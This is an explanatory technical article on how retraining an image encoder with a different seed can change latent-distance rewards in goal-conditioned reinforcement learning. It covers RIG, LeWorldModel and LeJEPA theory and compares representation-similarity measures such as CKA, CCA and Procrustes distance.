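# How much latent-distance rewards change when the encoder is retrained

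## How a distance between encoder outputs becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) to collect as much reward as possible over time. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy and the reward also take a goal as input, so a single agent can learn to reach many goals. A designer can specify a goal with a goal image, which is a picture of how the scene should look at the end, for example with the block in the corner or the drawer shut.

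One common way to compute a reward from the current camera view and a goal image uses an encoder, a trained neural network that maps an observation to a list of numbers. This list is called the latent, and its length is the latent dimension. A latent-distance reward rises as the distance between the latent of the current state and the latent of the goal falls. Training the encoder involves chance, so a second run produces a network with different weights and possibly a different measure of how near the agent is to the same goal.

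Comparing the two images pixel by pixel needs no encoder, but it works badly. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, point out that similar arrangements of the world can give very different images. Large objects also contribute more to the pixel difference than small ones. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the robot arm dominates the difference even when the task concerns something else. And once a small object no longer overlaps its goal position, the pixel difference is about the same whether the object is near or far. Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, plotted this for a ball in a U-shaped maze filmed from above. The pixel distance fluctuated around one level until the ball came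 close to its goal, which it reached after four seconds. Even afterwards the distance never fell to zero, because the two images never matched exactly.

### An early system

Nair and colleagues named their method reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG). Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) call it the seminal work and build on it in *Imagine Beyond!*.

RIG begins by collecting pictures. An exploration policy moves a robot arm about at random while a camera records 10,000 images, or only 100 for the simplest task, moving the arm to a point. On these images RIG trains a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image *s* into a latent *z*, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the latent. Strictly, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution *q*(*z*|*s*), with a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and training maximizes

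E[log *p*(*s*|*z*)] − β · KL(*q*(*z*|*s*) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term favors accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the divergence of the encoder's Gaussian from a standard Gaussian (mean zero, unit variance). The weight β sets the balance between the two terms, and Nair and colleagues set it to 5. Neither term contains a goal, an action or a distance between two states. After training, RIG uses the mean of the encoder's Gaussian as the latent.

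RIG then fits a Gaussian to the latents of the collected images and samples latent goals from it, which are the "imagined" goals of the title. The policy practices reaching each goal, and every step that ends in a state with latent *z*′ earns the reward −‖*z*′ − *z*_g‖, where *z*_g is the latent goal. Because the reward depends only on these two latents, RIG can also assign a new goal to an old step, recompute the reward and learn from the step again. After practice, when a user supplies a goal image, the encoder converts it into a latent goal and the policy tries to reach it.

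On a real arm that pushed a puck, RIG left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its goal over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for a baseline that used pixel distance for its reward. The baseline also fed raw images to its policy, so the reward alone does not explain the gap. When Nair and colleagues changed only the reward in simulation, latent distance still led to faster learning than pixel error.

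They also tried a latent distance that weighted each coordinate by the encoder's precision (the inverse of its variance). This distance had a stronger theoretical justification, since minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing the probability of the latent goal given the state. But the agent learned much better with plain Euclidean distance, so they kept that. They suspected that very small variances had made some of the precision-weighted rewards extremely large.

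RIG keeps updating the encoder during practice, using newly visited states. The reward for a fixed goal image therefore drifts within a single run, even without separate retraining. Castanet and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the policy determines which images the encoder trains on, and the latent space can come to over-represent the places the agent visits often.

Florensa and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that RIG's latents carry no information about how many actions separate two states. A position just beyond a wall can look much like a position just in front of it, and training an encoder to reconstruct images does not push their latents far apart. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) still trains a variational autoencoder and uses the negative Euclidean distance to a goal image's latent as the reward. Its new step is to have a vision-language model pick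 the goal image from the agent's own camera views to fit a written instruction.

### LeWorldModel

More recent work drops both the decoder and the learned policy. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model, a network that predicts what an action will do, and then uses it to search for good actions. Later papers call the system LeWM.

The encoder has about 5 million parameters and turns a 224 × 224 picture into 192 numbers. A predictor of about 10 million parameters takes recent latents and an action and outputs the latent it expects next. The two networks train together on recorded episodes, which contain images and actions but no rewards. The loss has two terms:

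‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(*Z*),

where *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted latent, *z*ₜ₊₁ the latent of the picture that actually followed, and *Z* a batch of latents. The prediction term on its own has a useless perfect solution, called collapse, in which the encoder maps every picture to the same point. SIGReg, a regularizer, rules this out by pushing the latents towards a standard Gaussian. It projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions and measures, along each, how far the projected values depart from a standard normal distribution. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, latents that pass in every direction have the full Gaussian distribution.

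To reach a goal, LeWorldModel encodes the current image and the goal image. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, uses the predictor to roll each one out, and computes the squared distance from the predicted final latent to the goal latent. It keeps the 30 sequences with the smallest distances, fits a new sampling distribution to them and draws again, for up to 30 rounds. The agent carries out the resulting plan, which covers 25 time steps, then observes again and replans. Training uses no reward, but the negative squared distance serves as one during planning. Because the planner only ranks the sequences, the distances affect the plan only through their order.

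Maes and colleagues tested the system on four simulated tasks, which many follow-up papers have reused. The success criteria below are the ones You and colleagues list.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Recorded training data | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Move a dot from one room through a doorway to a target in the other | 10,000 episodes from a noisy hand-written rule | Dot within 16 pixels of the goal |
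| Reacher | Bring a two-joint arm into a target pose in a plane | 10,000 episodes from a trained policy | Joint error under 0.05 radians |
| Cube | Pick up a cube with a robot arm and place it | 10,000 scripted episodes | Cube center within 4 cm of the goal |
| PushT | Push a T-shaped block into a target pose | 20,000 expert episodes | Pusher and block within 20 pixels, block angle within 20° |

In the original test, the start and the goal come from the same recorded episode, 25 steps apart, and the agent has 50 steps to reach the goal. Maes and colleagues report success rates of about 87 percent on TwoRoom, 86 on Reacher, 74 on Cube and 96 on PushT. *LiND-JEPA* (2026), which averages over three training seeds, reports that LeWorldModel's success rate across the four tasks falls from 82.5 percent for near goals to about 42 percent for far ones.

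Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) found that two earlier projects had implemented substantially different versions of TwoRoom. On Cube, 38 percent of the start and goal pairs sampled by the original method already meet the success criterion before the agent moves. When You et al. removed these pairs and changed a few other settings, one trained model's success rate fell from 68 to 48 percent.

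Every criterion in the table uses the simulator's true positions and angles, not a latent distance. A success rate therefore tests the encoder, predictor and planner together, along the routes the agent took. It does not determine what the latent distance was elsewhere.

### The forms of the reward

Here *z* is the latent of the current state, *g* is the latent of the goal, and *d* is the Euclidean distance ‖*z* − *g*‖. The simplest reward is −*d*, which RIG and GoalLadder use. Reversing the sign of LeWorldModel's planning cost gives the squared form, −*d*². *XIRL* (2021) uses −*d*²/κ, where the constant κ is the average distance from the first frame of a demonstration to the goal. Its goal is the mean latent of the final frames of many demonstration videos.

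Cosine similarity, *z*·*g*/(‖*z*‖‖*g*‖), compares the directions of two latents and ignores their lengths. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) uses it as one of two options and notes the drawback that it compares against the whole goal image, so the robot's position counts heavily alongside the object's. When latents have unit length, *d*² = 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so cosine similarity ranks states in the same order as distance does.

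The reward exp(−*d*/τ) stays between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ sets how fast it decays as the distance *d* grows. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) proposes this form for an industrial arm, with latents scaled to unit length. It uses a bank of successful endings instead of a single goal image, and *d* is the mean squared distance to the nearest few.

A threshold turns the distance into a reward of 1 if *d* < ε and 0 otherwise. *Wish you were here* (2021) uses this reward for a robot hand. The reward is sparse, since an agent that never gets close learns nothing from it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents negative distance as the usual remedy.

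Finally, the reward can be the decrease in distance over one step, *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁, as in Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. Over an episode these decreases add up to the starting distance minus the final one. With γ for the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, the step reward splits into two parts:

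*d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)(−*d*ₜ₊₁) + (*d*ₜ − γ*d*ₜ₊₁).

The first part is the negative distance, scaled down. The second is potential-based shaping, a bonus that can speed up learning but cannot change which policy is best. So this reward has the same best policy as −*d*. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds only the shaping part to the environment's reward. There, a different encoder could make learning slower or faster but would not change the best policy.

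The rewards −*d*, −*d*² and exp(−*d*/τ) all rank states in the same order, but they can favor different actions when outcomes are random. Suppose one action always leads to a distance of 2, and another leads to a distance of 0 or 4 with equal probability. Under −*d*, both actions have an expected reward of −2. Under −*d*², the first action is better, with an expected reward of −4 versus −8. Under exp(−*d*/τ) with τ = 1, the second action is better, with an expected reward of about 0.51 versus 0.14.

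### Distance fields, goal rankings and success sets

The distance field of a goal gives the latent distance from every state to that goal. The goal ranking orders the states by this distance, from nearest to farthest. A success threshold, like the ε of the 0/1 reward, is the latent distance below which a state counts as having reached the goal. The success set contains all states whose distance to the goal is below this threshold.

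TwoRoom is small enough to measure latent distance to a goal from almost every position. You et al. placed the dot at each of 1,882 free positions on a fine grid, encoded each image and computed its distance to the goal's latent. For one such goal, they compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by true walking distance through the doorway. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map, so a smaller latent distance did not indicate a shorter walk when the dot was far from the goal.

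They also examined three failed attempts, in which the agent stopped 93, 109 and 83 pixels short of its goal. In the distance fields for those attempts, the stopping points were among the nearest 5, 30 and 3 percent of all positions to the goal, respectively. A success threshold that accepted the nearest 5 percent would have counted the first and third attempts as successes.

*Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports a more favorable result for the same system. Along held-out demonstrations, LeWorldModel's latent distance correlates at 0.65 with the number of time steps between two frames. This need not conflict with the grid result, because recorded demonstrations follow sensible routes, whereas the grid covers every corner of both rooms. *Progress-JEPA* also notes that planners of this kind rank futures by the geometry of the latents. LeWorldModel's loss has no term that enforces the ranking its planner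 relies on.

### What fixes the reward

A latent-distance reward depends partly on a goal that the designer states explicitly. In the basic case, this goal is an image. XIRL uses the final frames of demonstrations instead, and GoalLadder uses a sentence.

The designer chooses a second group of things for other reasons: the training data, the training objective, the encoder's architecture, the latent dimension, and normalization (any rescaling of the latents before the distance is computed). Maes and colleagues adopted SIGReg for its "simplicity, scalability, and stability". They added a layer with batch normalization after the encoder because the existing layer normalization kept SIGReg from working properly. These are sound engineering reasons, but they don't concern which states should count as close to a goal. Nair and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because the agent learned better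 with it, so the distance function belongs in this group too.

The boundary of this group is not sharp. *FF-JEPA* (2026) states that the term which prevents collapse "determines what the latent represents", and compares four candidates, choosing one for each benchmark by how well the planner then reaches goal images. Ma and colleagues go further. They found that standard pretrained encoders, though good at perception, make poor distance rewards, so they trained their encoder to make distance to the goal track progress towards it. In both cases the designers had goals in general in mind, but not the goal in a particular image.

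That leaves the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. It sets the initial weights and the order of the data, and in LeWorldModel also the random directions that SIGReg tests. Someone may type the number in, but nobody has a reason to prefer 1 to 2. (A designer who trains ten encoders and keeps the one that performs best has turned the seed into a choice of the second kind.)

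Together these inputs determine the goal content of the reward, meaning how it ranks states and which states count as success. A designer who supplies a goal image presumably assumes that the image determines most of this content. One way to check is to retrain the encoder with a different seed, keeping the image and every design choice the same, and compare the two distance fields to see how much of the ranking and the success set stays the same. Maes and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel with other seeds, other latent dimensions and another architecture, but they report success rates rather than this comparison.

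## Which changes to an encoder alter the reward and which do not

Retraining can change every number an encoder outputs without changing the reward, because the reward uses only distances between latents. Suppose a function *T* converts the latents of one encoder, *f*, into those of another, *f*′, so that *f*′(*s*) = *T*(*f*(*s*)) for every state *s*. The table sorts the possible forms of *T* by their effect on the reward.

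| Change from one encoder to the other | Distances to the goal | Goal ranking | Success set at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, reflection or shift | Same | Same | Same |
| Uniform scaling | All multiplied by one factor | Same | Grows or shrinks |
| Unequal stretching | Multiplied by a factor that depends on direction | Can change | Can change |
| Bending | Change by amounts that depend on position | Can change | Can change |
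| Merging of states | Zero for any state merged with the goal | Can change, with new ties | Can gain states that no threshold excludes |

A rotation, reflection or shift has the form *T*(*z*) = *Qz* + *b*, where *Q* is an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that preserves lengths. Subtracting one latent from another cancels the shift, and *Q* does not alter the length of what remains:

‖(*Qz* + *b*) − (*Qg* + *b*)‖ = ‖*Q*(*z* − *g*)‖ = ‖*z* − *g*‖.

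This holds only if the same encoder supplies both latents. A goal latent saved from the old encoder is useless for measuring distances to the new encoder's latents, even if the two encoders differ only by a rotation. Rotation and reflection also leave cosine similarity unchanged, but a shift changes it because the angles are measured from the origin.

Uniform scaling, *T*(*z*) = *cz*, multiplies every distance by *c*. A fixed success threshold ε then counts a state as a success if its old distance to the goal was within ε/*c*. The best policy under the reward −*d* stays the same, unless the designer has added other terms, such as a penalty on energy use, because scaling changes their relative weight. Under the reward exp(−*d*/τ), scaling can change which action is best even without other terms. Suppose one action always leads to a distance of 2, and another leads to 1 or 4 with equal probability.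 With τ = 1, the second action is better, with an expected reward of 0.19 versus 0.14. If all latents shrink tenfold, the first is better, with 0.82 versus 0.79.

Stretching the latent space by different factors in different directions can change which of two states is closer to the goal. If the smallest factor is *a* and the largest is *b*, every distance ends up between *a* and *b* times its old value. Two states can therefore swap order only if the ratio of their old distances to the goal, larger to smaller, is below *b*/*a*, so a mild stretch reorders only states that were almost equally far from the goal. Still, any inequality between the factors will swap some pair of states. Among invertible linear maps, only rotations, reflections, uniform scalings and their combinations preserve every ranking.

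### A four-point example

In a simple example world, the state is a position on a plane. The goal is G = (0, 0), and three other states are A = (3, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (2, 2). A plain encoder outputs the position itself. A stretched encoder multiplies the first coordinate by 0.8 and the second by 1.25.

| State | Plain latent | Distance to G | Stretched latent | Distance to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
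| A | (3, 0) | 3 | (2.4, 0) | 2.4 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| C | (2, 2) | 2.83 | (1.6, 2.5) | 2.97 |

From nearest to farthest, the plain encoder ranks the states B, C, A, and the stretched encoder ranks them A, B, C. For the same goal, an agent that could finish in either A or B would therefore choose B under the plain encoder and A under the stretched one. With a success threshold of 2.45, only B would count as a success under the plain encoder, and only A under the stretched one. A and B swap places because the ratio of the stretch factors, 1.25/0.8 ≈ 1.56, is slightly larger than 1.5, the ratio of A's original distance to B's.

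Bending the latents can preserve the ranking for one goal and change it for another. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) scramble some of their test data with a spiral that rotates each point about the origin by π times its distance from the origin. If an encoder bent the plain latents in this way, A would move to (−3, 0), B would stay put and C would move to about (−2.74, −0.69). All three would keep their distances to G, so their ranking for that goal would not change. But if B were the goal, C would go from being tied with G for nearest, at a distance of 2, to being the farthest, at 3.84.

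Merging discards information. For example, an encoder that output only the second coordinate would map A and the goal to the same point, so A would count as a success under any threshold.

### Why reading out the position does not settle the matter

A common test of an encoder is a linear probe, which fits a linear formula that predicts some known quantity, such as position, from the latents. The formula copies the two numbers from the plain latents, and multiplies the first stretched latent by 1.25 and the second by 0.8. Both predictions are perfect, so both encoders get the top score. Applying any other invertible linear map to the plain latents would also leave the score unchanged, however extreme the stretching. A probe can detect merging and some bending, but it doesn't measure the distances between latents.

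Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, trained LeWorldModel's architecture on TwoRoom and compared two of the resulting encoders on the same 4,000 held-out frames. Linear probes recovered the dot's position almost perfectly from both, with *R*² values of 0.9977 and 0.9971. But the effective rank, which measures how many directions the latents spread over, was 18.6 for one encoder and 67.8 for the other, out of a possible 192. Rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling all preserve effective rank, so the two encoders' distances must differ by more than a common factor. Singh did not compare goal rankings. The two runs also prepared actions and pixels differently and used one seed each, so the gap in effective rank does not measure seed variance.

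This limitation affects how to explain LeWorldModel's results. On TwoRoom, it plans less well than an older world model, PLDM, but does as well or better on probes. According to Singh, Maes and colleagues suggested that the cause is therefore the predictor or the planning procedure rather than a less informative representation. The four-point example allows another explanation, because an encoder can keep all the information and still order states poorly.

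### When every seed should give the same reward

In general, retraining a generative model is not guaranteed to preserve the distances between its latents. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) show in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* that two equally good models can have latents that differ by any smooth invertible map. Klindt and colleagues found conditions under which one training method determines the distances.

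The method is LeJEPA, which pulls together the latents of two related views, such as nearby video frames, and uses the same Gaussian regularizer as LeWorldModel, SIGReg. The theorem concerns an idealized "Gaussian world" with these properties:

- The state consists of *N* true variables, *w*, which are independent and have standard Gaussian distributions.
- Between views, every variable changes by the same rule, *w*′ = ρ*w* + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1.
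- The picture is an unknown function of *w*, possibly a very nonlinear one, which a suitable encoder can undo.
- The latent dimension equals *N*.

Let *h*(*w*) be the latent of the picture that shows state *w*. Training minimizes the alignment loss E‖*h*(*w*′) − *h*(*w*)‖², subject to *h*(*w*) having a standard Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues prove that this loss cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)*N* and reaches this minimum only when *h*(*w*) = *Qw* for some orthogonal matrix *Q*, so every optimal encoder recovers the true variables up to a rotation or reflection.

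In the proof, minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing the correlation between a latent coordinate's values in the two views, because each coordinate has unit variance. A coordinate splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree *k* has a correlation of ρ^*k* across the two views. With ρ = 0.95, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.95 and a purely quadratic one about 0.90. Any nonlinear part therefore lowers the correlation, so the optimum must be linear. The Gaussian constraint then rules out unequal stretching, because stretching or shrinking a direction would give the latents the wrong variance along it.

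Two training runs that both reach the optimum map the true state *w* to latents *Q*₁*w* and *Q*₂*w*, which differ only by a rotation or reflection. Distances, rankings and success sets are therefore the same for both runs. The latent distance also equals the true distance ‖*w* − *w*_g‖, where *w*_g is the true state at the goal.

In the theorem, "true distance" is measured after dividing each variable by its standard deviation in the training data. Suppose the positions in the four-point example are in meters, and the data have a standard deviation of 1.25 m along the first axis and 0.8 m along the second. Dividing by these values multiplies the axes by 0.8 and 1.25, as the stretched encoder does. Every optimal seed would then rank A first because of how the training data are spread, even though distance in meters ranks B first.

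Linear changes to an encoder can be harmless or harmful. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) defines a representation as linearly identifiable if it equals *Aw* for some invertible matrix *A*. Both the plain and the stretched encoder meet this definition, but preserving goal rankings requires the stronger result that *A* is orthogonal. The paper's method then searches for a further rotation that gives each true variable its own coordinate. This helps a user who wants to inspect or adjust one variable at a time, but it leaves every latent-distance reward unchanged.

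### Near-optimal training and planning

Real training stops short of the optimum. Let δ be the excess of the alignment loss over the minimum for the latents' total variance, and *e* the deviation of the latents' covariance matrix from the identity. Klindt and colleagues prove that some orthogonal *Q* satisfies

E‖*h*(*w*) − *Qw*‖² ≤ *D* + (*e* + *D*)², where *D* = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

For *N* = 2 and ρ = 0.95, the minimum loss is 0.2. If a run ends 1 percent above this minimum with the covariance exactly right, the bound is about 0.0215, which means a typical error of at most 0.15 per latent. With the plain coordinates of the four points as *w*, B must stay ahead of C if no point has an error above 0.15, because their distances differ by 0.83 and the errors can reduce that gap by at most 0.6. C and A could swap, because their distances differ by only 0.17. The theorem limits only the average error,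 though, so a rarely visited state or an unusual goal could have a much larger one.

In simulations with 2 to 2,048 true variables and five seeds at each size, linear probes recovered the variables with an *R*² above 0.999. Klindt and colleagues also measured how far the fitted linear map was from orthogonal, which matters more for rankings. This deviation averaged at most 0.035 at every size, whereas the stretched encoder would score 0.47 despite its perfect *R*². For 32 variables or fewer, they trained three encoders per seed and kept the one with the lowest loss, so those results leave out some of the variation an ordinary user would see.

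A further theorem shows that if *h*(*w*) = *Qw* and rotation does not change the costs, planning with latents gives the same optimal actions and expected cost as planning with the true variables. Squared distance to the goal meets the cost condition when one encoder produces both the state and goal latents, because they then rotate together. A distance that weights coordinates unequally, such as the precision-weighted one that Nair and colleagues tried, does not meet it. The theorem also assumes that the planner has a correct model of how actions change the latents. LeWorldModel has to learn this model, and its predictor can differ between seeds even when its distances do not.

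### Where real tasks depart from the theory

TwoRoom is far from meeting the condition on latent dimension, because the goal and the dot's position amount to a two-dimensional problem and LeWorldModel encodes it in 192 numbers. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) describes the task as having low intrinsic dimensionality but also uses 192 dimensions. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that when the latent space has more dimensions than the state, a Gaussian target does not determine which subspace encodes the state. If all 192 coordinates had unit variance and were uncorrelated, the part that is linear in position could account for at most 2/192 of the total variance, or about 1 percent, and nonlinear functions of position would dominate the distance.

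Klindt and colleagues tested surplus dimensions on a smaller scale. They encoded a two-variable world, scrambled by the spiral, in 16 dimensions. A linear probe recovered the two variables almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.998), but linear functions of those variables explained only about 65 percent of the latents' variance. In a different simulated world with eight variables, also encoded in 16 dimensions, the surplus dimensions collapsed and did no harm. They did not check whether different seeds filled the surplus dimensions with the same functions.

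There is a theoretical reason to expect that they might not. Consider a simplified regularizer that asks only for unit variance and zero correlation, and give a two-variable Gaussian world three latent dimensions. The two variables take up two of them. For the third, every quadratic function of the right size gives the same loss, so nothing in the training objective favors one over another. Three of the equally good choices rank the four-point example in three different ways:

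| Third coordinate | Distance of A | Distance of B | Distance of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁*w*₂ | 3 | 2 | 4.90 | B, A, C |
| (*w*₁² − 1)/√2 | 7.04 | 2 | 4 | B, C, A |
| (*w*₂² − 1)/√2 | 3 | 3.46 | 4 | A, B, C |

SIGReg is stricter than this and might break the tie, since none of these third coordinates has a Gaussian distribution. But the example shows that an encoder can encode the position perfectly in two coordinates while the ranking still depends on what the third happens to encode.

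Other departures from the Gaussian world could distort the reward in the same way on every run. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee a linear optimum. In TwoRoom, walls confine the dot, so its position cannot be Gaussian. The same analysis suggests that if all the variables share a non-Gaussian distribution and change at the same rate, the optimum applies the same nonlinear function to each variable and is otherwise unique up to rotation. Distances would then agree across seeds but differ from the true distances.

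Variables that change at very different rates cause a similar problem. When the fastest changes more than twice as fast as the slowest, the encoder can gain more from a quadratic function of the slow variable than from the fast variable. For example, if the correlation between views is 0.99 for the slow variable and 0.97 for the fast one, the quadratic function has a correlation of 0.98 and displaces the fast variable. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution in their experiments. After the substitution, states that differ only in the fast variable get the same encoding, and this would happen with every seed that reached the optimum.

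Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of the same Reacher arm with two sets of joint angles, and the choice of data made a large difference. When they drew the angles from a Gaussian world, the latents recovered them with an *R*² of up to 0.95, and the results were almost identical across three seeds. When they took the angles from the recorded episodes that LeWorldModel uses, *R*² never exceeded 0.50. With frames four steps apart, the share of the latents' variance that was linear in the angles had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across seeds. This describes variation in the encoders' linearity; the study did not measure how much goal rankings changed.

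LeWorldModel also compares the next latent with a prediction, whereas LeJEPA compares two latents directly. A flexible predictor could compensate for nonlinear distortion in the encoder without increasing the loss, so different seeds could distort the latents differently. In simulations with eight variables, adding a predictor hardly changed recovery (*R*² of 0.988 with a nonlinear predictor and 0.989 without one), but Klindt and colleagues have not proved that training always avoids such distortion.

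## Measuring how alike two retrained encoders are

Comparing two encoders' latents number by number is uninformative, because a rotation can change every number without changing the reward. Representation-similarity measures avoid this problem in different ways, but all of them use the latents that both encoders produce for the same *n* inputs. The first encoder's latents form the rows of a matrix *X*, and the second's form the rows of *Y*, in the same order. Centering each matrix, which means subtracting its average row from every row, removes any shift.

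*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sorts the common measures into three families: spectral, which compare the main directions of variation; neighborhood, which compare each input's nearest neighbors; and geometric, which compare whole sets of pairwise distances. Researchers use all three to compare networks in general, but a reward has the narrower requirement that both encoders put the states in the same order for a given goal.

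### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks, and it has become one of the most popular measures. The linear version takes three steps. For each encoder, compute the dot product of every pair of centered latents, which gives an *n* × *n* similarity matrix. Write each matrix out as one long list of *n*² numbers. Then take the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result simplifies to

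CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling don't affect it, and these are also the linear changes that preserve every goal ranking.

If the score is exactly 1, the two similarity matrices are proportional. The squared distance between inputs *i* and *j* is *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ, where *K* is the similarity matrix, so the distances are proportional too. Both encoders therefore rank the tested inputs in the same order by distance to any goal among them.

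A CKA score slightly below 1 guarantees much less than a score of 1. For the plain and stretched encoders of the four-point example, CKA is 56.4/(7.97 × 7.73), or about 0.91. But for goal G, the plain encoder ranks the points B, C, A and the stretched encoder ranks them A, B, C, a rank correlation of −0.5. The stretch changes each distance by at most 25 percent, which keeps the similarity matrices much alike but is enough to move A from last to first.

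With more inputs, CKA has a second problem. It pools all pairs of inputs, whereas the reward for one goal uses only the pairs that include that goal. For the 1,882 TwoRoom positions that You et al. encoded, that is 1,881 of about 1.77 million pairs, or 0.1 percent. If a retrained encoder moved one goal image's latent among those of the other room and left every other latent in place, the ranking for that goal would change drastically, but CKA would barely fall.

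CKA also gives the most weight to the directions in which the latents vary most. Kornblith and colleagues show that its numerator is a sum over pairs of principal directions, one from each encoder, with each pair's agreement multiplied by the product of the two variances. Suppose one latent coordinate tracks a robot arm, with variance 1, and an uncorrelated one tracks a block, with variance 0.1. A second encoder keeps the arm coordinate but replaces the block coordinate with an unrelated one, also with variance 0.1. CKA is then 1/1.01, or 0.99. Yet among states with the arm in the same place, latent distance ranks states by the block's position under the first encoder and by the unrelated coordinate under the second.

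Nor does a score of 0 mark the level of chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after randomly shuffling which input goes with which latent in one encoder:

√(*P*_X *P*_Y) / (*n* − 1),

where *P*, the participation ratio, is an effective number of directions over which the latents spread. For the four points this comes to 0.61, which makes 0.91 look less impressive. Two encoders that spread their latents evenly over 192 directions would average 0.48 on 400 pictures and 0.02 on 10,000. A debiased version of CKA has an average of zero under shuffling. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA settled at about 10,000 images. A version that emphasizes small distances needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were chosen.

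Another criticism is that CKA can change substantially without a corresponding change in what the network does, which Davari and colleagues showed in work cited by *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady, 2026). Notaro and colleagues trained networks to recognize imagined movements from brain recordings, and added a loss term that rewarded high CKA between different people's data. Raising the weight of this term from 0 to 30 did not make distance rankings more consistent, as the rank agreement of distances on held-out data fell from 0.153 to 0.135.

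### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each latent space such that the two projections of the same inputs correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, whose projections are uncorrelated with those of the first, and continues until one space has no directions left. The squared correlations are often averaged to give a single summary score.

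Any invertible linear map leaves this score unchanged, so the plain and stretched encoders score a perfect 1. CCA therefore fails to detect the stretch, as the linear probe does. It does better than CKA in the arm-and-block case, because the two correlations are 1 and 0 and the score drops to 0.5. Singular vector CCA first discards the directions with the least variance, and projection-weighted CCA gives them less weight, so both lose some of this advantage.

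Kornblith and colleagues prove that if the latent dimension is at least as large as the number of inputs, any measure unchanged by invertible linear maps gives every pair of encoders the same score, apart from degenerate cases. CCA is such a measure, so a CCA score for LeWorldModel's 192-number latents means little unless it is computed on many more than 192 pictures.

Perfect CCA guarantees the same goal rankings if both encoders' latents have unit variance in every direction and no correlations, because the only linear maps between them are then rotations and reflections, which preserve distances. SIGReg is designed to produce such latents, but the encoders that Singh trained had low effective ranks, which shows that training can end far from this goal.

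Procrustes distance removes only the rotation. After centering, it finds the orthogonal matrix *Q* that brings the second set of latents as close as possible to the first and measures what remains:

*p* = min over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖.

*Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks* (Duong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of "shape metrics", which differ in how they preprocess the latents and which transformations they allow. Whitening the latents first gives a distance closely related to CCA. Unlike a similarity score, a shape metric obeys the triangle inequality, so a researcher can treat a collection of trained encoders as points in a space and see which are neighbors.

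Procrustes distance also gives a guarantee when it is above zero. Each input has some error left after the alignment, and the squares of these errors add up to *p*². Two states can swap order only if their errors plus twice the goal's error add up to at least the gap between their distances to the goal. That sum is at most √6 · *p*, so two states keep their order if their distances to the goal differ by more than this. For the four points, *p* is 0.71 and the limit is 1.73. The distances of A and B to the goal differ by only 1, so they can swap.

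The guarantee weakens as the test set grows, because *p* adds up the errors from all inputs, while a swap involves only three inputs. On 1,882 positions, the gap would have to exceed 106 times the root-mean-square error to rule out a swap. If every error were of typical size, a gap of four times that error would be enough. The bound that Klindt and colleagues proved for near-optimal training has the same weakness.

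### Comparing distances and neighbors

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, builds a dissimilarity matrix for each encoder from the distances between every pair of inputs in its latent space. It then correlates the entries of the two matrices, using each pair once. With brain recordings, researchers judge the result against a noise ceiling, the highest agreement that noisy data could show. An encoder that always gives the same latent for the same picture has no such noise, so its ceiling is 1.

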